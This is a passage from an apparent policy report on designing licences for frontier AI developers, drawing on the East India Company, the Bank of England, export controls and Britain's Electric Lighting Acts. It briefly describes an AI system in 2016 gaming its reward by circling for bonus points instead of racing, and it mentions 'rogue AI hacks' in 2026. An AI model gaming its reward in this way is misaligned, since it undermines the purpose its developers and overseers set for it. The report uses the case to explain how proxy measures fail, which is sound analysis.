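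Illinois required audits, while California removed the reward for them and left them optional. The Illinois requirement is some evidence that a condition doesn't always need an exchange. It is weaker evidence of whether the duty will last, and the companies may have supported it partly because they hoped Congress would soon replace the state laws with a single national one. OpenAI now says that liability rules should not include "blanket safe harbors".

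### The East India Company

Britain had much longer experience of trading privileges for duties. Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. By 1765 the Company was also collecting Bengal's taxes and governing millions of people. From 1767 it paid the British state £400,000 a year, and in return ministers largely left its new territory alone.

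That bargain collapsed in 1772. The Company ran short of cash after a terrible famine in Bengal, heavy military spending and a credit crisis in London, and had to ask the government for a loan. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million, limited its dividends until it repaid the money, and passed the Regulating Act. The act put a governor-general and a council in charge of Bengal, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence from India. The Company needed the state more than the state needed it, but ministers couldn't let it fail, because the taxes on its tea were an important source of revenue. They also helped it sell surplus tea in America, which provoked the Boston Tea Party.

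The 1773 act controlled the Company badly, and ten years later Charles James Fox introduced a bill to take power from its directors. Seven commissioners named in the bill would have run the Company's affairs for four years.

Edmund Burke defended the bill in the House of Commons on 1 December 1783. He agreed that charters that restrain power, such as Magna Carta, deserve great respect, but said the Company's charter created power and a monopoly. Burke held that anyone with power over other people holds it in trust for their benefit, and that Parliament was responsible for how the Company used its power because Parliament had granted it. He argued that "if the abuse is proved, the contract is broken," and that although the Company had paid for its charter, Parliament could not have sold its duty to protect the people of India.

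Burke thought an abuse was sufficient only if it affected something important, was serious in itself and was habitual rather than accidental, and if the Company was incapable of reforming itself. He spent much of the speech trying to show that the Company's case met all four tests.

William Pitt and his allies replied that a charter was property, bought with loans and services to the state. They argued that if a majority in Parliament could seize one company's rights by accusing it of misconduct, no charter was safe, including the Bank of England's. Fox pleaded necessity, which Pitt called "the argument of tyrants". The opponents also pointed out that the seven commissioners were all allies of the government, and that the government would gain control of a huge number of well-paid jobs.

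Burke had the better argument about the charter, because a company that governs people should not be able to treat its power over them as private property. But his opponents were right to worry about who would judge the abuse, since the politicians accusing the company stood to gain from a conviction. An AI licence that ends for serious abuse should therefore leave that judgment to someone who won't take over the company's business.

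The Commons passed Fox's bill, but the House of Lords rejected it after George III let it be known that he would consider its supporters his enemies. The king then dismissed the government and made Pitt prime minister. In 1784 Pitt obtained much of the same control with the Company's agreement. A new Board of Control could direct the Company's political and military decisions, while the directors kept the trade and most of the appointments. The Company was behind on its taxes and feared another bill like Fox's, and Pitt wanted its support in that year's election.

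At the next renewal, in 1793, Britain had just gone to war with France and wanted stability and money. The Company kept its monopoly for another twenty years, apart from a small allowance of cargo space for private merchants. It agreed to pay the state £500,000 a year out of its surplus, but its own wars in India used up the surplus and it paid very little.

By 1813 Napoleon's blockade had shut British manufacturers out of much of Europe, and they wanted to sell to India. The Company had needed government loans again and could not resist. Parliament opened the Indian trade to other merchants and left the Company only its monopolies on tea and on trade with China. It also required the Company to set aside 100,000 rupees a year for education in India.

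In 1833 Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of the China trade and made it close its commercial business. The Company was still useful as an administrator, so it went on governing India for another twenty years, now "in trust" for the Crown. This made Burke's idea law, half a century after his speech. The shareholders did well out of the change because Parliament guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year, paid from Indian taxes. Under the same act, no Indian was to be barred from office because of religion, birthplace, descent or colour, but no Indian entered the senior civil service until the 1860s.

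In 1853 the East India Company had little left to bargain with. Parliament let it continue only until further notice, gave the Crown six of the eighteen seats on its board, and replaced the directors' patronage with competitive examinations. In 1858, after the rebellion of the previous year, the Crown took over the government of India. Shareholders kept receiving their dividend until the state bought them out in 1874.

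Over these 85 years the state gained power over the Company by taking its functions away one at a time. By 1858 the state's own officials had spent decades directing Indian policy. A government that depends on an AI developer could likewise build up its own capacity before it needs it. The history is less encouraging about duties to the public. Each bargain set careful terms for loans, dividends and trade, but the duties owed to Indians were small or poorly enforced, and Indians had no vote on any of them.

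### The Bank of England

The Bank of England's charters are better evidence of when a state renegotiates. In 1694 the Bank lent the government £1.2 million at 8 per cent for a war against France, and received a charter guaranteed for eleven years. After that, the government could dissolve the Bank by repaying the loan and giving a year's notice, but it never did. Parliament renewed the charter nine times by 1844, sometimes long before it had to.

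The Bank of England usually gave money and received protection from competitors. Parliament chartered a rival in 1695, the Land Bank, which failed to raise its capital. The Bank then made sure its 1697 charter ruled out any other bank created by Parliament. In 1708, in exchange for another loan, Parliament banned groups of more than six people from banking in England. The Bank lent £1.6 million without interest in 1742 and paid £110,000 for its privileges in 1764.

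Broz and Grossman (2004), in *Paying for privilege*, tested whether the state's need for money explains the timing of the renewals, using yearly figures for the government's budget and the Bank's share price over 151 years. Their Cox proportional hazards model estimates how much a factor such as a deficit raises or lowers the chance that Parliament will replace the current charter in a given year. It doesn't assume anything about how that chance changes as a charter gets older.

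Broz and Grossman measured the budget balance as revenue minus spending, divided by the sum of the two. When this balance worsened by one percentage point, a new charter became about 6.6 per cent more likely. Britain was at war in 70 of the 151 years, and its deficits were much larger than usual in those years. Broz and Grossman say that renewal was 50 per cent more likely in wartime, but the ratio they report, 0.497, implies that it was about twice as likely.

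They also found that a 1 per cent rise in the Bank's share price over the previous year made a new charter about 13 per cent more likely. They think Parliament treated a high price as a sign that the Bank's monopoly had become too profitable, and renegotiated to claim some of the profit. This result is less convincing, because their graph shows that the average share price fell before renewals and rose afterwards.

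The study covers only nine renewals, and few records survive of who proposed each one. The model also fits badly after 1800, when the government could borrow more easily from the general public. Broz and Grossman suggest that this is why the state's deficits no longer determined the timing of renewals.

A 1781 debate shows how the pressure worked. The charter had five years left, and the American war had left the navy with expensive debts. Lord North, the prime minister, proposed to extend the charter to 1812 in return for a £2 million loan at 3 per cent. He put the public's gain at between £300,000 and £500,000. Sir George Savile replied that the public "had an estate to sell", and that North was selling privileges worth several million pounds for about £150,000. He thought Parliament would get a better price by waiting until the war was over. Parliament approved the extension by 109 votes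 to 30.

Savile may have been right about the price, but the loans were valuable. O'Brien and Palma (2022), in *Not an ordinary bank but a great engine of state*, credit the Bank with helping Britain to become the leading world power. The trouble was that the government negotiated when it was desperate. An expiry date gives the state a chance to ask for better terms, but a government in a crisis can lose that chance by renewing years early. One that urgently wanted a new model for its armed forces might well extend the developer's licence in the same week. Forbidding early renewals, or requiring a separate vote in the legislature, would help.

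### When the bargain wears out

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain", in which power shifts to the host country after a foreign company invests in a mine. At the start, the country needs the company's money and skill, and the company can choose among several countries, so it gets low taxes and a long concession. Once it has dug the mine, it can't take the mine away. The risk of finding no ore has gone, local people have learned how to run the business, and the original terms start to look too generous. The government then raises taxes or demands a share.

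Chile's copper mines followed this course. In 1955 Chile cut taxes to attract investment from the American companies that owned its largest mines. In 1967 it bought 51 per cent of the biggest underground mine, and in 1971 it nationalised the large American-owned mines. The government then deducted what it called excess profits from the compensation, so the two main owners were due nothing for most of their property.

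The pattern is weaker in other industries. In 1987, the political scientist Stephen Kobrin studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He found that bargaining power affected the terms but didn't steadily shift to the host country as it had in mining. Where technology kept changing, the company lost bargaining power slowly, if at all, and could even gain it, because a country that seized a factory would still need the company for newer products.

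An AI data centre resembles Vernon's mine because nobody can move the building with its power lines and cooling plant. The model running in it is more like Kobrin's factory product, since the developer can copy the weights to another country within hours or days if the law allows it, and will probably have a better model within a year. The host government may also come to depend on the model in a way that few governments ever depended on a mining company.

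The table returns to the hypothetical developer that spends $10 billion, and follows it over five years as the government gradually adopts its models.

| Time | The developer's position | The government's position | Who can more easily refuse new terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | It has built nothing and can choose another country | It runs its services without the model, but wants the investment | The developer, if several countries are competing for it; the government, if its market is too large to lose |
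| Year 2 | It has spent the $10 billion, and its chips are still new and valuable | It has a few trial projects and could return to its old systems within weeks | The government |
| Year 5 | It has earned back much of its money, the first chips are ageing, and it can build its next data centre elsewhere | Its hospitals and tax offices rely on the model, and many of the staff who knew the old systems have left | The developer, unless the government has another supplier ready |

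In this example, the government's power rises at first, as Vernon would expect, and then falls. The timing could easily differ. A developer that plans a large extension in year 2 is still choosing where to invest, so it keeps more of its power. A government that adopts AI slowly might remain independent for ten years.

Leverage also depends heavily on what else the government controls. The United States has authority over the leading American developers' headquarters, staff and exports, and its export controls of June 2026 took two models out of use worldwide. A small country that only hosts a data centre has no such power. It could seize the building, but the developer could cut off access to the model, leaving the country with only ageing chips.

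In year 0, the government should protect its bargaining position for year 5. It could require that public bodies be able to switch to another developer's model, and test this every year by running part of a service on that model. It could also secure the right to keep using the current version for a year or two if negotiations fail. The government would have to pay for a second supplier that it may seldom use. But British ministers were in a much better position with the Bank of England once they had other lenders.

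In year 2 the government will also be tempted by hold-up, which means demanding better terms once the developer has already invested. That would deter the next developer. The government would do better to use its strong position to enforce the original terms strictly, so that audits and inspections are already routine when its leverage starts to decline.

### Would a government that owns shares enforce more?

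In 2026 American politicians on the left and right proposed that the public should own part of the AI companies. *AI*, from the free-market think tank American Action Forum, describes two versions. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50 per cent tax on leading developers, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to citizens and use board seats to block harmful decisions. President Trump preferred to negotiate, and said he had discussed partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in which the government would share the profits. OpenAI had itself proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026, and it reportedly might donate shares to start one.

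Ownership could strengthen enforcement by giving the government information that an outside inspector would struggle to get. A director sees plans before the company carries them out, and can object before it has spent the money. With enough votes, the government could also stop a weak safety policy without proving that anyone had broken the law.

However, a government that owned shares would bear part of the cost of its own rules. If it owned half of a developer and a safety condition reduced the company's value by $10 billion, the public fund would lose $5 billion. American Action Forum expects a government with shares in companies to protect them from competitors and favour them for public contracts. It also warns that officials on the boards of several rival developers might together steer the whole industry. The think tank opposes state ownership in general, but its argument here is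 hard to dismiss.

In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke environmental laws more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them. These were mostly local bodies that governments owned outright, so the effect might be weaker for a minority stake in an AI company. But the finding is consistent with Britain's experience with the East India Company, where the company's payments of £400,000 a year gave ministers a reason to limit their scrutiny of its conduct in Bengal.

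A government that owned shares in a developer would probably be stricter about conditions that protect its investment, such as keeping model weights in the country, and less strict about those that reduce its profits, such as delaying a lucrative release for another month of testing. A "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions but little or no claim on profits, avoids much of this conflict. The American government took one in US Steel in 2025, with a veto over matters such as moving production abroad. An AI version could cover the sale of the company or the removal of its safety auditor. If the public also wants a share of the profits, a separate fund without votes could collect them, and the safety regulator should have no part in managing it.

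In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes spreading ownership much more widely by leaving development to private companies whose shares anyone in the world could buy, including other governments. The country where a company is based would still regulate and tax it. Bostrom thinks this would be easier to start than a government-run effort like the Manhattan Project, and would share the gains more broadly. He adds that a project would need the support of both the company and the host government, so each would in effect have a veto.

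Bostrom's model has mixed effects on the enforcement of licence conditions. The host government would own less of the company than under Sanders's plan, so strict rules would cost it less. But pension funds and foreign governments around the world would hold the rest, and they would have the same financial reason as any other investor to oppose a costly condition. A foreign government with 1 per cent of the shares would receive dividends, but it could not inspect a data centre or stop a release. People who own no shares would have even less protection. The model therefore relies on the host government to regulate well, and it would still need a licence or a statute to set out what the developer must do.

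## Writing obligations that still apply after the technology changes

Suppose a state grants a licence on condition that nobody can steal the developer's most powerful model. The drafters have to turn that aim into a clause that an inspector can still apply in ten years, when thieves will have new tools and the model may run on hardware not yet designed.

### Four ways to write the same duty

The drafter can set a fixed number, name an ability that triggers extra protection, require certain steps, or require the developer to show a result. The table applies each type of obligation to the theft of model weights.

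| Form of duty | Example clause | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | The data centre may send out no more than 50 gigabytes a day | Engineers fit the same ability into a smaller file, which a thief can copy sooner |
| Capability threshold | Once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must protect it against foreign spies | The test misses the ability, or the next danger is one that nobody listed |
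| Required process | An outside firm must try to steal the weights every year, and the developer must fix the weaknesses it finds | The firm keeps using old methods, or the developer hires a lenient one |
| Outcome to be shown | The developer must satisfy the regulator that foreign spies could not steal the weights | Nobody can prove this, so the result depends on how much evidence the regulator will accept |

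A fixed limit in a licence can become too weak to protect a model's weights even while the developer passes every inspection. Suppose the licence caps outgoing data at 50 gigabytes a day. If the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes, a thief needs twenty days to send them out, and the security staff have a good chance of noticing. If engineers later fit an equally capable model into 100 gigabytes, the thief needs only two days.

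A duty to test a model before release can take the same four forms. The licence could require 1,000 hours of testing, extra tests once a model can break into a company's network, a test plan that an outsider carries out, or evidence that the release won't make serious cyberattacks much easier. These clauses have much the same weaknesses as those in the table. For example, 1,000 hours allows 12,000 trials if a typical task takes the model five minutes, but only fifty if it takes twenty hours.

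Real laws mix the forms. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York uses the same line and the European Union uses 10^25, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*. The duty itself is a process, because a large developer has to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, but as the text quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows, the developer defines them. (METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.)

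A gap in any of these parts can leave a serious event uncovered. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack of summer 2026, which happened less than a year after the governor signed the law.

### How far a compute threshold drifts

Altman told the Senate in 2023 that a compute threshold would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. How often it has to change depends on how fast the algorithms improve.

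Suppose that in the year a law passes, a model needs 10^26 FLOP of training to find serious flaws in banking software. After t years, the same ability needs 10^26 / r^t, where r is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. If r is 3, the requirement falls to about 3.3 x 10^25 after one year, 1.1 x 10^25 after two and 3.7 x 10^24 after three. If r is 6, it falls to about 4.6 x 10^23 after three years, about 1.5 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A drafter who can tolerate a tenfold error would have to revisit a threshold set at 10^26 after about two years if r is 3, or about fifteen months if r is 6.

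Nobody has a good estimate of how fast the computation needed for a given level of performance is falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. One of the papers behind that range, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, found that the computation needed halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of nearly 3 a year. Their margin of error ran from five months to fourteen, which is a factor of roughly 5 a year down to 2.

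The highest estimates are hard to believe over several years. If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would need about 4.6 x 10^20 after three years, less than a six-hundredth of what GPT-3 took. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so a rate measured on the largest runs will exaggerate what a small developer can do.

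The rate of improvement may also be rising. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computation was not the cause. If that is right, a law based only on computation would have missed the speed-up. Outsiders can't check the finding properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

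The European Commission could already lower its computation threshold every year without new legislation, but each cut would add more ordinary developers to the regulator's workload. Even a fixed threshold catches more companies as computation gets cheaper, while also missing more dangerous models. Between 2017 and 2021, cheaper computing and better methods together cut the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy from $1,000 to $5. *The Closing Window* predicts that repeatedly lowering the threshold will eventually become infeasible, for example if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

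### What the count leaves out

A training threshold also does not count the computation a model uses when it runs, as the example of o1-mini and SB 1047 showed. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries the problem many times. It finds that no existing threshold attaches a duty to computation used at run time.

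Developers can also build on a model that someone else has paid to train. They can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation, or adapt an existing model by fine-tuning it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes scoring a model by adding the logarithm of its training computation to the logarithm of the computation spent running it, with a weight on each. With equal weights, a model trained with 10^26 operations that spends 10^14 on an answer scores 26 + 14 = 40. A model trained with 10^24 operations reaches the same score if it spends 10^16 on each answer. This improves on counting training computation alone, but after an open release the developer doesn't control how much computation users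 spend on each answer. A user with enough chips could push a model over the regulator's threshold months after the regulator had classed it as below it.

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different measure, perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. An employee of METR, writing in a personal capacity, called it a much better measure than computation alone because it reflects gains in efficiency. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the disclosure but points out that the score covers only the first stage of training and depends on how each company splits up its text. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same despite nearly three years of progress between them, so a licence that relied on perplexity would have treated them as equals.

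### Capability tests wear out too

A capability threshold avoids these problems because it is based on what the model can do. Nine of the twelve company safety policies that METR compared in 2025 used such thresholds. But applying a threshold requires a test, and tests for AI soon become outdated.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems run by the institute Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The correction dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so a licence that named the original version would have relied on a faulty test.

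METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31. Within four months the new tasks were no longer enough, because an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

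The numbers also depend on statistical choices that a lawyer would be unlikely to notice. In March 2026, METR found that capping task lengths at eight hours lowered the estimated horizons by 10 to 15 per cent. If a licence required extra safeguards from 12 hours, a model measured at 13 hours without the cap would be exempt if the cap were applied.

In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns in its title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff to judge, and the staff found none of them useful. The new tasks test judgment better, but they measure something different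 from the January tasks, so a licence that referred to "METR's tests" would have changed its meaning in November without anyone amending it.

A threshold defined in words can outlast any particular test, but then people disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After METR studied the company, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A licence with such a threshold would have to specify who decides whether it has been crossed.

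A threshold is also more durable if it is measured against a fixed baseline. OpenAI's policy sets its threshold at meaningful help to a novice in making a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Suppose that each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and that the threshold is a rise of 10 points. If the regulator compares each model with the one before it, five models in a row could add 25 points without any of them reaching the threshold. Against a 2021 baseline, the second model would reach it.

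### When a rule's measure parts from its purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the general problem. Some legal rules depend on a proxy, meaning something measurable that stands in for the rule's real purpose. The paper calls a rule misspecified when the proxy no longer serves that purpose.

The idea comes from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game. The purpose was to win the race, but they rewarded points as a proxy, assuming that the system would try to win. Instead, it learned that it could score more by driving in circles, collecting bonuses and crashing into other boats.

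A poor proxy can cover too little, too much, or both. Some error is worth accepting. A 55-mile-an-hour speed limit forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more easily than an instruction to "drive safely". The institute worries that new technology can make a tolerable error much larger.

American export controls on supercomputers are the closest historical parallel to a compute threshold. The government wanted to keep powerful computers from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It measured computing power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in 1991 it defined a supercomputer as any machine above 195 MTOPS.

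The definition worked at first. But computers improved quickly, and foreign companies were soon selling machines that American companies could not freely export. The controls cost American firms sales while doing less and less to keep powerful computers away from anyone. The Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999. In 2000 it raised the limit three more times, ending at 85,000, more than 400 times the original figure.

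By then, a bigger problem than the number itself was that the limit applied to single machines. In the late 1990s, engineers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, and anyone could buy the parts because no single machine came near the limit. For nearly seven years, until the government adopted a different measure in 2006, the United States restricted exports using a number that had little to do with the danger.

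The government changed this rule's limit six times in six years. The updates kept pace with faster machines but couldn't address clusters, because the rule measured the wrong thing. A regulator that lowered an AI training threshold every January could make the same mistake if the danger had moved from training to computation at the time of use.

The institute suggests using fewer proxies, reviewing them often and writing the purpose into the rule so that courts can interpret it sensibly. It admits there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. A purpose clause can't extend a rule to new technology that its definition plainly excludes. In 1992 Congress put royalties on digital music recorders, but its definition left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player,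 the court recognised that its reading would make the law largely ineffective, but still held that the definition did not cover the device.

### Duties that update themselves

Some clauses can adjust without an amendment. For example, a threshold could cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest known training run. If that run used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26 FLOP.

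This keeps the number of covered companies small, but it can make the rules less protective. Suppose the largest run next year uses 4 x 10^27 operations. The line rises to 4 x 10^26, and a developer planning a run of 2 x 10^26 is no longer covered. If training methods have become six times as efficient in the meantime, that developer's model will be at least as capable as the previous year's leader. The drafter could prevent this by letting the line fall but never rise, though the rules would then cover more companies each year. The regulator would also need to publish the line, because developers can't see how much computation their rivals have used.

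The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. A developer whose new model reaches the top tier must therefore define another, so it always has to think about the next danger. But developers set the tiers themselves, and could set the next one so high that their models are unlikely to reach it soon.

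A licence can also refer to a standard that another body revises. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for boilers and pressure vessels, but it has to approve each new edition before its rules refer to it. This is slower than adopting every revision automatically, but it stops a private committee from changing the law. On a committee for AI standards, many of the experts would probably come from the companies being regulated.

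ARI would have the government set the standards itself. A federal regulator would revise them on a fixed cycle and could add new kinds of risk but not remove old ones. It could replace a technical requirement with a better one, but the public's margin of safety could never fall below the previous cycle's level. This protects well against backsliding, provided the regulator can compare safety margins under two quite different methods. ARI would also have Congress list broad categories of automated AI research that developers must report on and let the regulator specify the measurements, so the reporting duty could survive a change in how developers build models.

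The last kind of self-updating duty requires the developer to show that its systems are safe, using the best methods available at the time. British employers have had such a duty since 1974. They must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", which courts read as requiring a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A safety device that was too expensive in 1990 can become compulsory when its price falls, without any change in the law. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

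After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain also began to require a safety case for each offshore installation. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the operator has identified the main dangers and controlled them. An AI developer could make the same kind of argument about the theft of its model weights, and would have to revise it when thieves found new methods.

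### Who decides what counts as safe?

One objection to broad duties is that they let the developer define compliance. The developer writes the safety case and knows its model best, so the regulator may not know enough to disagree. In her commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the proposal never defines "severe risk", even though its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. The annual audit would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. She also warns that an institution that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party.

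The objection has a precedent in the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. The manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and that the people involved had treated it as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft with a thirty-year record must be safe. A proper safety case could have revealed the fault.

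ARI's reply is that an outside auditor may check whether a developer follows its framework, but only the government may decide whether the framework is good enough. If they disagree about a safeguard, further development or release would stop until they settled the matter. California may be moving in this direction too. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state published recommendations in November 2026, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers.

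This reply is convincing only if the regulator can do the work. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, so a developer could not show safety on that point by any accepted method, and a strict regulator might stop everything. It would be more reasonable to reserve that strictness, like the licence requirement itself, for irreversible steps.

Companies can evade even precise rules. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its chips to fall just inside the limits and kept selling them there until the government tightened the rule a year later. A broad duty would have been harder to design around, though Nvidia would also have found it harder to know which chips it could sell.

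Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a particular new technology tend to be brittle, entrench established companies and displace older legal principles. He is right about the brittleness. But courts usually apply some of those older principles, such as the law of negligence, after someone has been harmed, which is late if the harm is the theft of a model that can't be recalled.

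British safety law offers a good compromise by letting the regulator issue an approved code of practice alongside the broad duty. The code gives employers a fairly clear idea of what the regulator expects. If an employer is prosecuted and hasn't followed the relevant part of the code, it has to show that it met the duty in some other way.

A licence could require the developer to prevent theft of its model weights so far as reasonably practicable. The regulator's code would contain the details, including the limit of 50 gigabytes a day, and the regulator would choose the outside firm that tries to steal the weights each year. A compute threshold would cover large models automatically, while a capability test could bring in smaller ones. When engineers shrink the model to 100 gigabytes, the regulator can change the limit. Until it does, a developer that knows the old limit no longer protects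 the weights would still have to take any further precautions that are reasonably practicable.

### A checklist for a draft clause

- **Does the clause name the harm it is meant to prevent?** A future official can't tell whether a number has gone out of date without knowing what it was for.
- **Could a developer comply fully while that harm becomes more likely?** The drafter should try the clause on a smaller model, a fine-tuned copy of someone else's model, and a model that thinks for much longer.
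- **What happens when a test reaches its ceiling?** One safe answer is to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if the test can no longer measure it.
- **What is the baseline?** A comparison with last year's models may never detect a danger that grows in small steps.
- **If the line moves by itself, which models does it release from the rules?** They may be more dangerous than the models that it covered when it was written.
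- **Who decides whether the developer has complied, and can they see the evidence?** An assessor who depends on the developer's summary is in a weak position to disagree with it.
- **Who has to act if there is no agreed way to measure the risk?** If the clause is silent, the developer will probably go ahead.
- **How would the regulator find out that the measure had stopped working?** Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* argues that oversight systems should be able to detect when their own instruments are failing. A regulator could test a few exempt models every year and see whether any of them match the covered ones.

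## Setting the length of the licence and what happens at its end

A short licence gives the government frequent chances to revise the conditions or refuse renewal, while a long one gives the developer time to recover its investment. The choice is unusually hard for frontier AI because the investment is huge and the technology changes within months.

### Three, five or twenty-one years

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a data centre and a training run, then earns $2.5 billion a year after running costs. Ignoring interest, it recovers its money in four years.

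A three-year licence leaves the developer $2.5 billion short. If a renewal would bring in another $7.5 billion, the developer needs at least a one-in-three chance of getting it to break even on average. A five-year licence gives the developer a profit of $2.5 billion without any renewal. A 21-year licence would bring in $52.5 billion if the chips and the model stayed useful for that long, which they almost certainly wouldn't.

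If the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months, roughly the pace in several estimates from 2026, the three terms span 9, 15 and 63 doublings. A model that starts with one-hour tasks would reach 512 hours, about three months of full-time work, by the end of the three-year licence. After five years it would reach 32,768 hours, or about sixteen years. After 63 doublings the task would take longer than the age of the universe, so these figures extrapolate a trend and are not a forecast. But even a three-year licence could easily end with models that its drafters did not anticipate.

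A fixed term also discourages investment more as its end approaches. If the developer builds a second $10 billion data centre in year three of a five-year licence, it has only two years left to earn the money back. It will probably wait, unless it expects a renewal or knows that someone will pay for the data centre.

The government can ease the conflict by setting different lengths for different parts of the bargain. A contract for cheap electricity could run for ten years while the permission to release models runs for three. The developer then risks less by investing, and the government doesn't have to commit to keeping today's safety conditions for a decade.

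### Britain's Electric Lighting Acts

In the 1880s Britain tried to make private electricity monopolies last no longer than necessary, because gas companies had long exploited their local monopolies. A parliamentary committee had recommended in 1879 that an electricity monopoly should last only for "the short period required to remunerate" the company. The local authority could then buy the equipment "on easy terms", according to a House of Lords debate in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

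The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let a local authority buy out a private supplier after 21 years. According to Kennedy and Delargy (2025) in *The False Start*, investors disliked the price because the authority had to pay only the second-hand value of the equipment, however profitable the business had become. Critics called this a "scrap metal" valuation.

In a Commons debate that August, also in Hansard, one speaker accepted that companies would not invest their capital if the term was too short. But he opposed giving everyone 21 years, because a small installation didn't need that long, and he secured an amendment that made 21 years the maximum.

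Two years later, nobody was supplying electricity under the Act. The companies asked for 42 years and for a price based on the value of a working business. In 1888 Parliament gave them the 42 years and reduced the power of local authorities to obstruct them. Investors had begun funding new supply companies in 1887, when they could see the change coming.

The short term seems to have held the industry back, and many people at the time thought so. In a 1962 article, the historian Thomas Hughes treated the legislation as an important cause of Britain's lag between 1882 and 1888. Other historians have pointed to cheap gas, a weak economy and the difficulty of getting patent rights from foreign inventors.

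Kennedy and Delargy mostly blame a stock market crash. In 1882 British investors put £2.2 million in cash into 39 electrical ventures. Almost half went to one company, Anglo-American Brush, and the firms that had bought rights to its lighting system. In August, Brush paid out the cash it had collected from those firms to its shareholders and directors. In December it demanded more money from shareholders to repay bank loans it had not disclosed. Its share price collapsed, and for years the surviving firms struggled to raise money for better equipment.

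Parliament passed the Act in the same month that Brush gave away its cash, so we can't tell the two explanations apart by their timing. Kennedy and Delargy do have evidence that determined companies could get around the Act. In Liverpool, a company founded in 1883 ran its cables over the roofs, because local authorities controlled only the streets. By 1887 it was doubling its capital.

They also argue that the fear of a forced sale was badly mistaken. Local authorities bought seventeen private suppliers before the First World War, and the investors earned an average return of 11.1 per cent a year. Only one sale, in Winchester, was compulsory. Liverpool's council paid £405,000 for a company in 1896 rather than wait four years to buy it.

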